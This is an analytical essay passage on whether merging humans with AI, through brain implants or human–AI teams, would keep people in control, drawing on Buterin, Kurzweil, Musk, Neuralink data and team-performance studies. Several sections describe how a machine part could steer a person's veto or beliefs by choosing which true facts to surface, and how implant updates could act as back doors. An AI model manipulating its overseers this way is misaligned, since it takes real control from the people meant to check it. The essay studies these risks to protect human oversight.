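In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin took it as given that superintelligence will run the world, so for him the question was "is it AI superintelligence, or is it human superintelligence?" He would start with tools that let a person and an AI improve a picture together. Next would come brain–computer interfaces, which would cut the time for each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and then perhaps biological improvements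 and uploading. He said he could be totally wrong about the path and that people should probably explore ten paths at once.

Ball expected everyone to have an AI assistant at first, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, then one of a hundred or a thousand. He thought augmenting the brain was "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up" with everything this would produce. But he wrote that nobody knows whether any such technology would let people keep pace, and that a better user interface might be enough. He argued for trying because humans "may well lose our primacy" otherwise.

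Wiblin replied that someone who wants to fly from New York to London as fast as possible wouldn't build a machine around a bird, because the bird would only slow it down. He expected the brain to slow down a fast AI in the same way, and thought the competition that pushes people to adopt AI would also push them to drop the human part. Yampolskiy predicts something similar for his hybrid type of control.

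Buterin pointed out that flight is easy to specify, whereas intelligence often succeeds through political games, for which evolution has prepared people well. He added that developers are already building an aeroplane around a bird, because they train AI on enormous amounts of human text and video. This shows that human culture is useful for making an AI, but not that a living brain would still add anything once the AI had learned from that culture. Buterin acknowledged that competition might eventually remove the human part, and said his first instinct then might be to leave on a spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light.

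Wiblin concluded that people would have to ban purely artificial superintelligence and insist on hybrids, which he called "a heavy lift". This creates a problem for premise 5, because people who could enforce such a ban would already have much of the control that merging was supposed to give them. Merging might still make a ban easier to maintain by giving developers something profitable to build, which Buterin considers an advantage over simply telling them to stop. But in that case people would stay in control mainly because of the ban.

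### How small the human part would become

Suppose the human and machine parts of a merged person start with equal computing power. The machine part then doubles n times while the brain stays the same. The human share of the total is

1/(1 + 2^n)

| Doublings | Machine part (brain = 1) | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

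Kurzweil welcomes this outcome. He expects merging to give people "millions of times" the computing power of their biology, slightly beyond the last row. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* quotes his prediction that by the late 2030s "our thinking itself will be largely nonbiological". Kurzweil's figures imply that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every 1.4 years since 2005. If the machine part grew at that pace, the human share would fall to 0.1% in about fourteen years. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months, and at that pace the fall would take less than six years.

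Letting the brain improve or giving it a head start would slow or delay the fall in the human share, but not prevent it. If the brain also improved by 10% with each doubling, its share after ten doublings would be about 0.25%. If it started with a thousand times the machine part's power, the two would be about equal after ten doublings, and the human share would then fall as in the table.

The human part of a merged mind could supply little of the computing power and still have much of the control, just as a driver steers a car while supplying almost none of the power that moves it. Perhaps the human part could set the goals, veto what it disliked and leave the rest to the machine. Ball envisions something similar, since he expects a person's limits to depend less on technical skill and more on the quality and number of their goals. Buterin likewise thinks involving people at each step of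 a decision would reduce the temptation to leave the high-level planning to AI.

The veto is less secure if the machine part also chooses which facts the human considers. Suppose a merged woman's machine part proposes that she sell her house and move to another city. When she hesitates, it brings to mind house prices, a forecast of her health and a memory of how lonely she was last winter. All of it is true, and she agrees. But she might have stayed if it had brought up different facts that were equally true. She could have said no at any point, but everything she weighed came from the part she was meant to be checking. Her veto gives her control only if she can compare those facts with other sources, such as a bank statement or a friend who remembers that she loved the house.

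A merged human might also lose control of her goals. Ball suggests that an AI with enough access to brain data could put a user's desires into words better than the user can. This would be helpful if she could still answer, "No, that isn't what I want," as writers do to their editors, but much less helpful if she relied on the machine part to know what she wanted.

She would also have too many choices to check. If the machine part made ten thousand choices a day and she examined ten, she would see 0.1% of them. She would need help to pick the ten that mattered most, and that help would presumably come from the machine part.

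A veto that doesn't depend on reasons would hold up better. She might adopt a rule that she takes no irreversible step until a week has passed and two friends who haven't merged have agreed. Even a very persuasive machine part couldn't get around this rule by persuading only her. Odysseus did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens. It worked because the crew had wax in their ears and ignored his orders to untie him. But this safeguard depends on other people whom the machine can't reach, and it would work just as well for someone who used an AI without merging with it.

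Competition would also discourage people from using their vetoes. Buterin told Wiblin that if any competition remains, the side that hands all its decisions to the machines will win. He was talking about people who hadn't merged, but similarly, merged people who often overruled their machine parts would lose to those who rarely did. Merged people could still refuse things they could recognise as wrong without the machine's help, such as cruelty to someone in front of them. They would have much less power over a long plan whose steps each looked harmless.

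### Whether merging would give humans and AI a shared interest

In 2017, Altman argued for merging with machines mainly to avoid conflict, not to keep pace with them. He wrote that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight. He therefore wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and thought a merge was probably the best case for humanity. Otherwise, people might serve as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a bigger one and is then no longer needed.

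Hudson objected that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people with them. If they would, they already have a good deal in common with people, and if they wouldn't, it is hard to see why they would agree to merge. Altman could reply that people should merge early, before the machines have any say, which would require an interface that works before superintelligence arrives.

Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if AI were part of people, its objectives might be tied to theirs more strongly than if developers only programmed those objectives in. This is plausible if the machine part depends on the person for its survival, as a heart does. But Kurzweil's virtual neurons would run in data centres, so they could continue without the brain, while the brain might have trouble without them. The person and the machine part would then share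 an interest in the person's survival only as long as the machine part, or its owner, had a use for the person.

Even parts of one body can harm each other. A cancer grows at the expense of the person who has it, although it dies with them. Merging with a badly aligned AI would bring that AI closer to the brain without correcting its aims, so people would have to solve much of the alignment problem before it was safe to merge. They would then have less need to merge in order to stay in control.

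Altman's argument also treats humanity as one side, but wars so far have been between humans. Merged people could still want the same territory, and their machine parts would make them much more capable. A merge might therefore prevent a war between humans and AI but leave people to fight each other with superhuman weapons. Altman called for worldwide coordination on the merge, which suggests he didn't expect it to unite people automatically.

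### Whether a separate party would remain

Kurzweil argues instead that AI will become part of us, which would settle the question of control if he were right. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him as saying that it won't be "us versus AI: AI is going inside ourselves". In TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he said, "We're not going to carry around a separate part." If the machine is part of the person, asking whether it controls the person would be like asking whether the left hemisphere of someone's brain controls them.

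The interview in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain?* (2013) extends this to ordinary devices. People who rely on calculators may forget how to do long division, but the calculators aren't going away, and such "brain extenders" are "part of who we are". On this view, even a human share of 0.1% wouldn't be a worry, because the other 99.9% would also be the person.

But calling something part of a person doesn't determine who can change it. A transplanted kidney becomes the recipient's own because the donor can't take it back or adjust how it works. Virtual neurons on a company's servers would be more like a rented flat. The company could alter them overnight, raise the price or stop the service, and a customer who had spent years thinking with them couldn't easily refuse the new terms. A calculator, by contrast, stays the same until its owner replaces it. PC Gamer's writer fears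 brains dominated by "software we don't understand and don't control on a personal level".

Even if a person owned the hardware and nobody else could touch it, the machine part might still have tendencies that the rest of the person couldn't correct. People already describe something similar as losing self-control, and having a craving that is their own doesn't make someone with an addiction any freer. If the machine part determined what the whole person did, regardless of the human part's objections, the human part would have lost control, even if both parts were considered one person.

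Kurzweil could answer that this divides the merged person in the wrong place. If the machine part holds the person's memories and values and does most of their thinking, the person may identify with it more than with the brain, just as people sometimes side with their considered judgement against a craving. This answer works if the values came from the person's own life and the person could have questioned them along the way, but much less well if the machine part supplied both the values and the feeling of agreeing with them.

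### Control from within

Ahmed Alsheryani supports merging, but in *Is it time for humans to merge with AI?* (2025) he warns that machine intelligence might overtake the brain's own decision-making and subtly influence what people believe and do. He also warns that merging could create "a back door for other humans to control us". He still concludes that integration is a way to keep the singularity from being a threat, because "A creature cannot eliminate its creator." He gives no evidence for this principle, and people have been killed by fires they lit themselves.

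An implant could shape its owner's beliefs without inserting any false ones. Suppose it helps her remember things, and she is choosing between two candidates for mayor. She knows ten good things and ten bad things about each. If the implant brings to mind eight of the good things about one candidate and only two about the other, she can reason well from what she remembers and still vote as the implant's maker prefers. Search engines can already influence people through the order of their results, but anyone can compare two search engines. To learn what her implant had omitted, she would have to consult someone else or a diary from before the operation.

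The back door is a more familiar problem, because software needs updates to fix mistakes and anyone who can send an update can change what the software does. That might be the maker, a thief who had stolen the maker's passwords, or a government with a court order. Ball asked what warrants and subpoenas would look like when there are records of what goes on inside people's minds. If an implant could write to the brain as well as read from it, the same access might let the authorities influence a suspect's thoughts. If millions of people used the same model, one bad update could affect all of them on the same day.

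Buterin takes these dangers seriously and would ideally like a security-focused open-source movement, rather than companies with secret code, to take a leading role in developing brain–computer interfaces. Open code would let outside experts look for back doors. It would help less against subtle influence, because the behaviour of current AI models depends mostly on numbers set in training that nobody can interpret just by reading them. Most users would also still have to trust the experts, as they do with the software on their phones.

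Buterin also argues that the dangers of augmentation would be worse with superintelligent AIs that operate independently of people. He may be right about their power, but an independent AI has to persuade or threaten people from outside, where they can discuss what it is doing. An implant that can write to the brain could influence the same mind that has to notice the influence. These are different kinds of danger, and accepting the risks of augmentation doesn't remove the risks of independent AI as long as somebody can still build one.

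### Whether the merged being would be the same person

Even if a merged being had full control of itself, the human who merged might not have stayed in control, because the merged being might be a different person. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether someone who replaced or added to enough of their brain would still be the same person. If not, a person who merged to survive would have died and left a successor.

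The answer depends on what a person is. On one common view, which Kurzweil shares, a person is a pattern of information and so survives wherever the pattern continues. Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer* notes his suggestion that people might one day transfer their memories and personality to a digital medium. But a pattern can exist twice, a problem Schneider discusses. If a computer ran an exact copy of a man while he was still alive, their experiences would immediately diverge, and destroying his body would seem to kill him even if the copy kept running. So having the same pattern doesn't seem to be enough to make the copy the same person.

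Gradual replacement avoids creating a duplicate. If surgeons replaced 1% of a brain each month with parts that did the same job, the person would not disappear in any obvious month, although nothing of the original brain would be left after a little more than eight years. Kurzweil's plan instead adds virtual neurons and leaves the brain in place. The person would then have some claim to be the same person, but the merged being's thinking would resemble theirs less and less.

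Strad wonders whether people who could follow superintelligent reasoning would still feel human. Feeling human might be poor evidence that they still were, since the machine part could help produce the feeling. Torres thinks uploads would differ so much from biological people that they would be a new species. If so, uploading everyone would be the kind of succession Sutton accepts, and humans would have handed control to descendants who remembered being them.

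People also change a lot without merging. Few adults want what they wanted at six, yet we don't say that the six-year-old lost control to a stranger. But children grow up through experiences they share with others and largely understand, and no company supplies their adult values. For premise 5, it may therefore matter less whether the merged being is strictly the same person than whether the earlier person's aims guided the change and that person could have stopped it. People who merged in small, reversible steps would have a better claim to this kind of control than those who uploaded all at once.

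### Who would be able to merge

Torres also objects that only a few people would get to merge. Torres argues that the rich men who promote merging already separate themselves from everyone else with gated communities and bunkers, so they would never let the masses join them "on the cloud". Their habits don't show what merging would cost, though, and companies usually want more customers. But Torres also reports that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, so the loosest form of integration has already spread far beyond an elite. Kurzweil has told an audience that the later forms will reach everybody. He points out that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his latest book as it did in 2005.

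Falling prices would help latecomers less than that figure suggests. Suppose one person merges five doublings before another, and both machine parts then double at the same pace. The first person's machine part will always be 32 times as powerful as the second's. The second person can catch up only if the technology reaches a limit or the first stops upgrading. Meanwhile, early buyers might use their lead to decide who else could merge and on what terms. So eventual wide access wouldn't prevent a small group from taking control at the start, which was part of what worried Vinge's early reader about amplifying individuals.

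The best case in Altman's essay is a single team whose members all care about everyone else, so Torres goes too far in claiming that, by Altman's own account, the best case is for most people to be enslaved and then eliminated. But Altman doesn't explain how everyone would get onto the team, or what would happen to people who didn't want to join.

Equal access wouldn't satisfy Torres, who also objects to replacing humans with digital beings at all. Making merging affordable for everyone would address the complaint about inequality but make that replacement more likely. People who agree with Torres would mainly want the right to stay as they are, and so would many who simply distrust the technology.

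Ball supports the right not to merge, but he worries most about whether people could really use it. He thinks people who merged would probably outcompete those who didn't, "perhaps comically so", and that markets alone wouldn't protect anyone who refused. He therefore expects governments will eventually have to step in, although he is generally sceptical of regulating the merge. This protection would be hard to maintain if merged people also held most of the wealth and public offices, because those who had refused would depend on them to enforce it.

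## What brain interfaces and human–AI teams can do so far

Premise 5 depends on what integration can do in practice as well as in principle. Today's implants and human–AI teams are nothing like the merged minds Kurzweil describes, but they give some evidence about whether a closer link helps people direct machines and how long people remain useful as partners.

### The bandwidth argument

Elon Musk has made much the same case for brain implants for almost ten years. He argues that people take in a great deal through their eyes and ears but can tell a machine very little in return, because typing and speaking are slow. As AI gets faster, he says, people will have less influence on it and less to offer it unless they get a faster link. He expects such a link to let people and AI work together so closely that he calls it symbiosis.

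Elon Musk discussed merging humans with machines at the World Government Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2017, the year after he founded Neuralink to build the link. According to Fortune (2017), he said that merging was "mostly about bandwidth" and that a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". Bandwidth is the number of bits a link carries per second, and one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The Independent's *Elon Musk* reports that, in the same speech, he put the rate at a trillion bits per second for computers and about ten for a person typing on a phone.

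The argument has hardly changed since. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported Musk's worry that AI would get "bored" waiting for people, because talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree". He repeated the comparison in September 2026, in an interview with Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. 凤凰网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) reports that he put peak human bandwidth at about 100 bits per second and claimed that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment between people and machines. According to the article, he also admits that present devices are far from the interface he has in mind.

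The 2026 claim is about alignment, whereas the 2017 claim was about control. A faster link could help an AI learn what people want, but it wouldn't give people a way to stop an AI that did something else.

The link Musk hopes for may also not be fast enough by his own standard. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, he forecasts 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) five years later. A computer that communicates at a trillion bits per second would still be a million times faster than that, which is the gap between Vinge's prisoner and the masters outside. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, though, because the trillion counts everything that passes down a cable, while the human figure counts only choices that matter. A chatbot writing 100 words per second conveys about 500 bits per second if one counts its text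 the way researchers count a typist's.

In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain interfaces, Pugnet (2026) distinguishes "alignment-by-control", which restrains a machine from outside, from "alignment-by-integration", which connects human values to it directly. He predicts that only the second will last. Under his plan, brain interfaces would let people instruct AI faster and would also record brain activity as training data, so that AI could learn people's values directly instead of inferring them from what people write.

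### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that people don't have far more to tell a computer than their fingers can deliver, which would limit what a better link could add. They collected measurements made over most of a century and concluded that almost every kind of human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second.

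Their method is to ask how many different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. An advanced typist copies 120 words per minute, or two per second. At five characters per word, this gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Each character of English text carries only about one bit, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, because English is very predictable. Most readers who have got as far as "the next let" can supply the rest of the word. Typists rely on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random characters. Meister explained to The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that picking one of 1,000 takes about ten bits.

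Slow fingers might explain the typist's rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A recent record holder memorised the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, and then needed slightly longer to make the moves. The champion at memorising shuffled cards took in about 18 bits per second, and the champion at memorising binary digits took in about five.

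"About ten" bits per second describes these results only loosely. The same collection includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects, 39 for speaking and about 13 for listening to speech. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) also cites the figure of 39. Much of the difference between the speaking and listening figures arises because the first accounts for how well each syllable predicts the next, while the second accounts for much longer context. Still, a range of 5 to 50 is far below the billion or so bits per second that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can pass on.

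The main dispute is over whether to count unconscious tasks. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that unconscious ones such as walking could have much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, roughly estimates that describing a body's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 main groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, recorded ten times per second. That is an upper limit, because a walking person's joints move together in predictable ways. But the brain clearly handles fast control that Zheng and Meister's figure leaves out, and an implant might one day use it to run a robot arm or an exoskeleton. It is less obvious how it would help anyone supervise an AI system, which requires deliberate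 judgement.

Another doubt is that all these people were using ordinary bodies and tools. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, says the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings, and that how much faster is an open empirical question. He suspects it isn't orders of magnitude faster, because the brain evolved to control a body at the body's pace. Brain rhythms have kept similar frequencies across mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist quoted by Scientific American, thinks "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit on conscious thought.

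Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. They call his belief that his inner stream of thought is much richer "the Musk illusion". People could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as though they are thinking all of them. Meister told Scientific American that nobody knows why people can't have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. Removing that limit would give Musk's link much more to carry, but it would mean redesigning the brain rather than just connecting it to a computer.

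### Choosing among a million options

Suppose a city planner asks an AI system for park designs and gets a million of them. Telling the system which one she wants takes log₂(1,000,000) bits, or about 20. At 10 bits per second, that takes her about two seconds. An implant that carried 1,000 bits per second would cut this to about a fiftieth of a second, saving her slightly less than two seconds.

She also has to know which design she wants. Looking at each for one second would take her eleven and a half days without sleep. She would more likely ask the AI for a shortlist of ten, each with a 500-word description. At the 238 words per minute that Xie and Alanwar give for reading non-fiction, she could read all ten in about 21 minutes. Naming her favourite would require her to convey 3.3 bits, which would take a third of a second.

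The machine, however, would have supplied the other 16.6 of the 20 bits, about five-sixths of the selection. She would still be in control if she had set the criteria for the shortlist, could check a few of the rejected designs and could turn down all ten. These tasks take time and judgement but little bandwidth, so a faster link does little to stop the human share of a joint mind from shrinking. The planner falls behind because evaluating designs is slow, and a brain interface would not speed that up.

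Pugnet's training data partly escapes this objection, since a device could record brain activity that the person never turned into a decision. Jiang distinguishes an interface's capacity, which is how many neural signals it can record, from what those signals reveal. Some reveal a state of the brain, such as a word being prepared or a feeling of fatigue. A still smaller part reflects what the person has selected and is willing to stand by. More electrodes greatly increase capacity but add much less to this last part. A planner's implant might detect brief pleasure at a design that she would reject on reflection because the buses can't reach it. An AI trained on that signal would know her better and be better able to persuade her, but it wouldn't necessarily do what she wanted.

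### What implants can read

A brain implant records the electrical pulses of neurons near its electrodes, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movements. On 28 January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, which is about the size of a US quarter. In a cover story for LIFE, Ashlee Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circle of bone from Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads lined with electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

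Most figures for Neuralink come from the company. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a summary of the company's announcements, reports that several participants have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the average range for an able-bodied person using a mouse, and that one exceeded it in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining movements of ten fingers. If these claims are right, some paralysed people can now point at things on a screen about as fast as able-bodied people using a mouse.

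Bit rates from pointing tests vary with the test and aren't directly comparable with Zheng and Meister's. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured only about 5 to 6 bits per second for a mouse, and 0.3 to 0.5 for Brainfingers, a headband that requires no surgery. People who want to avoid an operation therefore still give up a lot of speed.

University groups did most of the early work on speech. Their participants try to speak, electrodes record activity in the brain areas that normally control the lips and tongue, and a neural network estimates which sounds the person intended. A language model then picks the most plausible words. At Stanford, Willett and colleagues (2023) decoded 62 words per minute for a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. At UC San Francisco, Metzger and colleagues (2023)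 reached 78 words per minute for a woman who had had a stroke. Both systems got about one word in four wrong, though the San Francisco system used a much smaller vocabulary. At UC Davis, Card and colleagues (2024) decoded speech more slowly but with 97.5% accuracy over eight months, and their participant used the system for 248 hours of conversation.

Neuralink began its own speech trial later. A Russian report, *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), repeats the company's claim that one participant reached 75 words per minute with a 5.8% error rate in the first week of use. F-NEWS's *Musk verspricht Telepathie per Hirnchip* says that six people are planned for the trial and notes that nobody has published independent performance data.

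The last column of the table applies the typist's formula to each speed, without deducting anything for errors.

| System | Words per minute | Word errors | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Davis speech implant (2024) | 32 | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| Neuralink finger typing (company claim) | up to 40 | not given | 3.3 |
| Stanford speech implant (2023) | 62 | 24% | 5.2 |
| Neuralink speech implant (company claim, one person) | 75 | 5.8% | 6.3 |
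| UC San Francisco speech implant (2023) | 78 | 25% | 6.5 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | – | 10 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | – | 13 |

These devices are a huge improvement for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person would do better with a keyboard. Musk predicted in October 2026 that Neuralink's product would eventually outpace both speech and typing, which NDTV Profit's *Neuralink Working On Technologies That Could Alter How People Perceive And Interact* calls a long-term ambition. The product could well become two or three times as fast as either. Jiang expects better decoding to bring real gains of this kind early on, then diminishing returns as the time a person needs to form and confirm an intention becomes the main limit.

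Conversation depends on timing and tone as well as speed. Neurotech Reports describes a later UC Davis implant that could let people who have lost their speech converse in real time. It produces a voice directly instead of waiting for a finished sentence, so the user can interrupt or change the tone of a word.

Confirming that a user meant to say something is already a practical problem. Kunz and colleagues (2025), at Stanford, decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The implants could also pick up some inner speech that people hadn't meant to share, so the researchers tested a lock that opened only when the user imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang". The system recognised the phrase more than 98% of the time. A lock like this slows the user down a little, but it lets them control when the system decodes their inner speech.

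In Neuralink's speech trial, according to the Russian report, a participant with ALS thinks "Hey, Neuralink" and then a task, and Grok, an AI agent from another of Musk's companies, takes over the computer and carries it out. This is the trial's most striking new feature, and it depends little on bandwidth. Zheng and Meister had proposed nearly the same thing without surgery for paralysed people who can still talk, who could say "Siri: sip beer" and leave the details to the machine. In both cases the person gets more done by delegating more, and has to trust the agent with everything the short command leaves out.

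### How many people have implants, and at what risk

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag. Seven of them had their operations in London between October and December 2025, according to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By late November 2026 the company claimed "30+ participants". It also announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it start a pivotal trial, a large, late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the permission covers only a study, that the implant remains experimental, and that the company hasn't said how many people will take part or when the trial will end. People with ALS may be eligible.

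At the end of 2025, Musk promised high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery at Neuralink for 2026, according to *Elon Musk* in Becker's Hospital Review. The company added only about ten people to its trials between January and November.

The known risks include infection and bleeding. Neuralink claims that its device has caused no serious adverse events, but thirty people are too few to rule out even fairly common ones. If a complication affected one patient in twenty, there would be about a 20% chance that none of the thirty would have it. The devices can also fail without injuring anyone. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back after surgery, and Musk told Lex Fridman that only 10 or 15% of the electrodes were working. Neuralink then changed its methods, and it reports a better signal in 18 of the next 20 participants.

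Every thread also displaces some brain tissue, which limits how many a surgeon can put in. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a possible way around this limit. Doctors would lay neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the brain, and the neurons would grow into it on their own. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would send them signals. The patent does not show that the method works in people.

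Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, hopes to connect with neurons through specially designed molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. It announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, with OpenAI as a leading investor. At its launch it described a research programme rather than a device. OpenAI's investment shows that a leading AI company takes closer integration seriously enough to pay for it, although Altman is on both sides of the deal as OpenAI's chief executive and Merge's co-founder.

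Implant manufacturers can also fail. Second Sight, which made retinal implants, ran out of money around 2020 and left about 350 people with hardware in their eyes that hardly anyone could repair, according to F-NEWS.

### Writing to the brain

To help people keep up with AI, a brain interface would also have to send information into the brain, and devices that do this are less advanced than those that read from it. Zheng and Meister considered retinal implants a failure because all the patients had remained legally blind. That judgement is now slightly out of date. In a trial published in 2025, a chip called PRIMA, which sits under the retina and works with a camera in a pair of glasses, clearly improved central vision in 26 of the 32 people assessed after a year. Touch signals have also helped. When researchers sent them from a robotic hand to a paralysed man's brain, he finished tasks with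 the hand in about half the time.

These devices replace a lost sense, but they don't show that knowledge could be put directly into a healthy brain. Healthy eyes already deliver far more information than people can use. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at about 100 million bits per second. If a planner has trouble understanding a park design, the cause isn't a lack of incoming data.

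Jiang thinks skills would be especially hard to upload. A pianist's ability depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her muscles and years of correcting mistakes by ear, so copying her brain activity into someone with different hands wouldn't make that person a pianist. An implant might speed up that person's practice, though. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly into the brain, and nobody has shown that one can. Such a device would help people keep pace with AI much more than anything in the table above, but it would also be a much greater threat to their control over their own beliefs.

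### Whether people and AI do better together

Integration in the loose sense needs no surgery, and researchers have tested it far more thoroughly. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published the main meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. They wanted to see whether the combination beat the better of the two, as it must if people are to add anything.

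On average, the human–AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant loss. They did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, so the AI helped the people more than the people helped the AI.

The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI brought a gain of 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people brought a loss of 0.54. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The people classifying birds seem to have known when to trust the AI over themselves. Those judging reviews did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI, but sometimes did.

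Teams also did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions, though the small gain in creative tasks could have been due to chance. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly before people had much practice with chatbots. Typically, the AI made a suggestion and a person then made the final choice. This set-up is a fairly good test of a human veto, which is what many proposals for keeping people in control amount to, but it is a poor test of a team in which each side does what it does best.

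Later studies fit the pattern in most respects. In a trial first released in 2025, Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people using their usual methods. These users left out details that the models needed, and they often missed the right answer among the suggestions. Communicating faster wouldn't have helped, because they didn't know what to say or which answer to believe. The trial does show a real communication bottleneck, though, and a supporter of Musk could fairly cite it.

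Human–AI teams get better results when someone has planned how to divide the work. In a Swedish breast screening trial with over 100,000 women, an AI system sorted the scans by risk so that one radiologist instead of two could read most of them. By 2025 the researchers had reported that this approach found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. In a study at Procter & Gamble by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), individual employees with AI came up with product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. Both studies show that people do better with AI than without it, but neither tested the AI alone, so they can't show that the people were still contributing.

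People are also poor judges of whether working with AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. A follow-up in early 2026 suggested that AI did speed programmers up. METR considered that result unreliable because so many programmers had become unwilling to do tasks without AI, which is itself some evidence that they would find it hard to give up.

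### Human–computer teams in chess

Chess is the one field in which people and machines have gone through the whole sequence. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

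In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the computer mattered more than the player's strength or the machine's power. Enthusiasts called such teams centaurs and expected them to do as well in medicine, business and war.

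The centaurs' advantage then faded as the programs improved. By the late 2010s, a player who overruled the best programs was more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one. Correspondence chess still lets players use computers and gives them days to think, but nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Chess may understate how much people can add in other fields, because it is probably a draw with perfect play and no partner can improve on a perfect move, while research and business have no such limit.

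In chess, the period of useful teamwork came after a machine had beaten the world champion and lasted about fifteen years, so being surpassed doesn't make people useless immediately. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program far better than any human professional, using a weakness that researchers had found with the help of another program. People may be able to find faults in a superhuman system if a machine helps them look, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise one. But developers can repair such weaknesses, and a system that could repair its own wouldn't stay exposed for long.

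### Partnership for a limited period

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much of the early research on computer networks, expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he described people setting the goals and judging the results while computers did the routine work. He had tracked his working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his thinking time getting ready to think, such as by finding data and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to help with that preparation, whereas Musk's complaint is that people's fingers are slow.

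Licklider granted that machines would probably surpass the brain in most of its functions eventually. He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do important military thinking on their own by about 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop a symbiosis between humans and computers and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he wrote, but he thought those years should be the most creative in human history.

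Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar made the idea more precise in a 2023 essay on "cyborg periods". In any field, people are better than AI at first. During the cyborg period that follows, the two together do better than either alone, and after that AI does best by itself. Fields go through these stages at different times, so the cyborg period in chess can end before the one in law or diplomacy has properly begun. Vaccaro's results seem to fit these stages, with the bird pictures in the cyborg period and the hotel reviews past it.

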